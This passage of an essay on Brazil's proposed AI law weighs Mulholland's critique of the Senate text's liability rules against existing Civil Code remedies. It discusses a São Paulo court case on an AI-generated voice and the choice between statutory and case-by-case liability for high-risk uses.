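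Mulholland also regrets losing the financial incentive that strict liability for high-risk systems gave companies to assess risks before anyone was hurt. In this account, the Senate text mainly deals with compensation afterwards. This criticism is persuasive about liability but overstated about the bill as a whole, because the Senate text still requires impact assessments for high-risk systems. Mulholland's comparison with the EU's AI Act has a similar weakness, since that law uses risk classes to set regulatory duties, not to decide who compensates victims. Mulholland also suspects that the change serves companies opposed to stricter liability, but infers this from the text and offers no evidence of who asked for it.

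Mulholland took a different view in 2022. According to Senado Federal, she told the jurists that Brazilian law already had mature solutions, that putting liability into the bill would be "very harmful", and that varying it by risk would be premature. At the time, the jurists were discussing a short bill of principles, which may explain the change.

Gustavo Tepedino and Rodrigo da Guia Silva, whom Mulholland quotes, still argue that new questions do not always need new legal solutions, because judges can usually interpret existing rules in light of the legal system's values. For example, Articles 932 and 933 of the Civil Code make employers pay for damage their staff cause at work, even if the employer was not careless, and Rosenvald proposed to the jurists that this should also apply to tasks a business delegates to an algorithm. The rejected candidate could use this argument to claim that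 the company should pay for damage caused by a biased program, as it would for damage caused by a prejudiced recruiter.

A São Paulo case gives weak support to both sides, since the decision did not settle who should pay. A professional announcer alleged that an advertising campaign had used the announcer's voice without permission, through a Microsoft Azure tool. The trial judge dismissed the claim because AI had generated the voice. On 31 October 2024 the state's Court of Justice annulled that judgment and ordered an expert comparison of the voices. It held that using a commercial AI tool does not remove the user's duty of care. In Mulholland's view, the court had to invent standards that Congress should have supplied. But the general duty of care was enough for the claim to proceed, as defenders of existing law would expect.

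Letting courts choose the liability regime case by case is easier to defend for compensating victims than for preventing harm. Courts can probably reach fair results with the Civil Code, especially with the help of the bill's Article 37, but a company deciding how much to spend on checking its training data needs to know the rule beforehand. Brazil had no proposed statutory list of high-risk uses when Teffé and Medon suggested the case-by-case approach, but the Senate text now has one in Article 14. Congress could state that those uses count as risky activities under Article 927 of the Civil Code, so that courts would have to choose a regime only for other uses.
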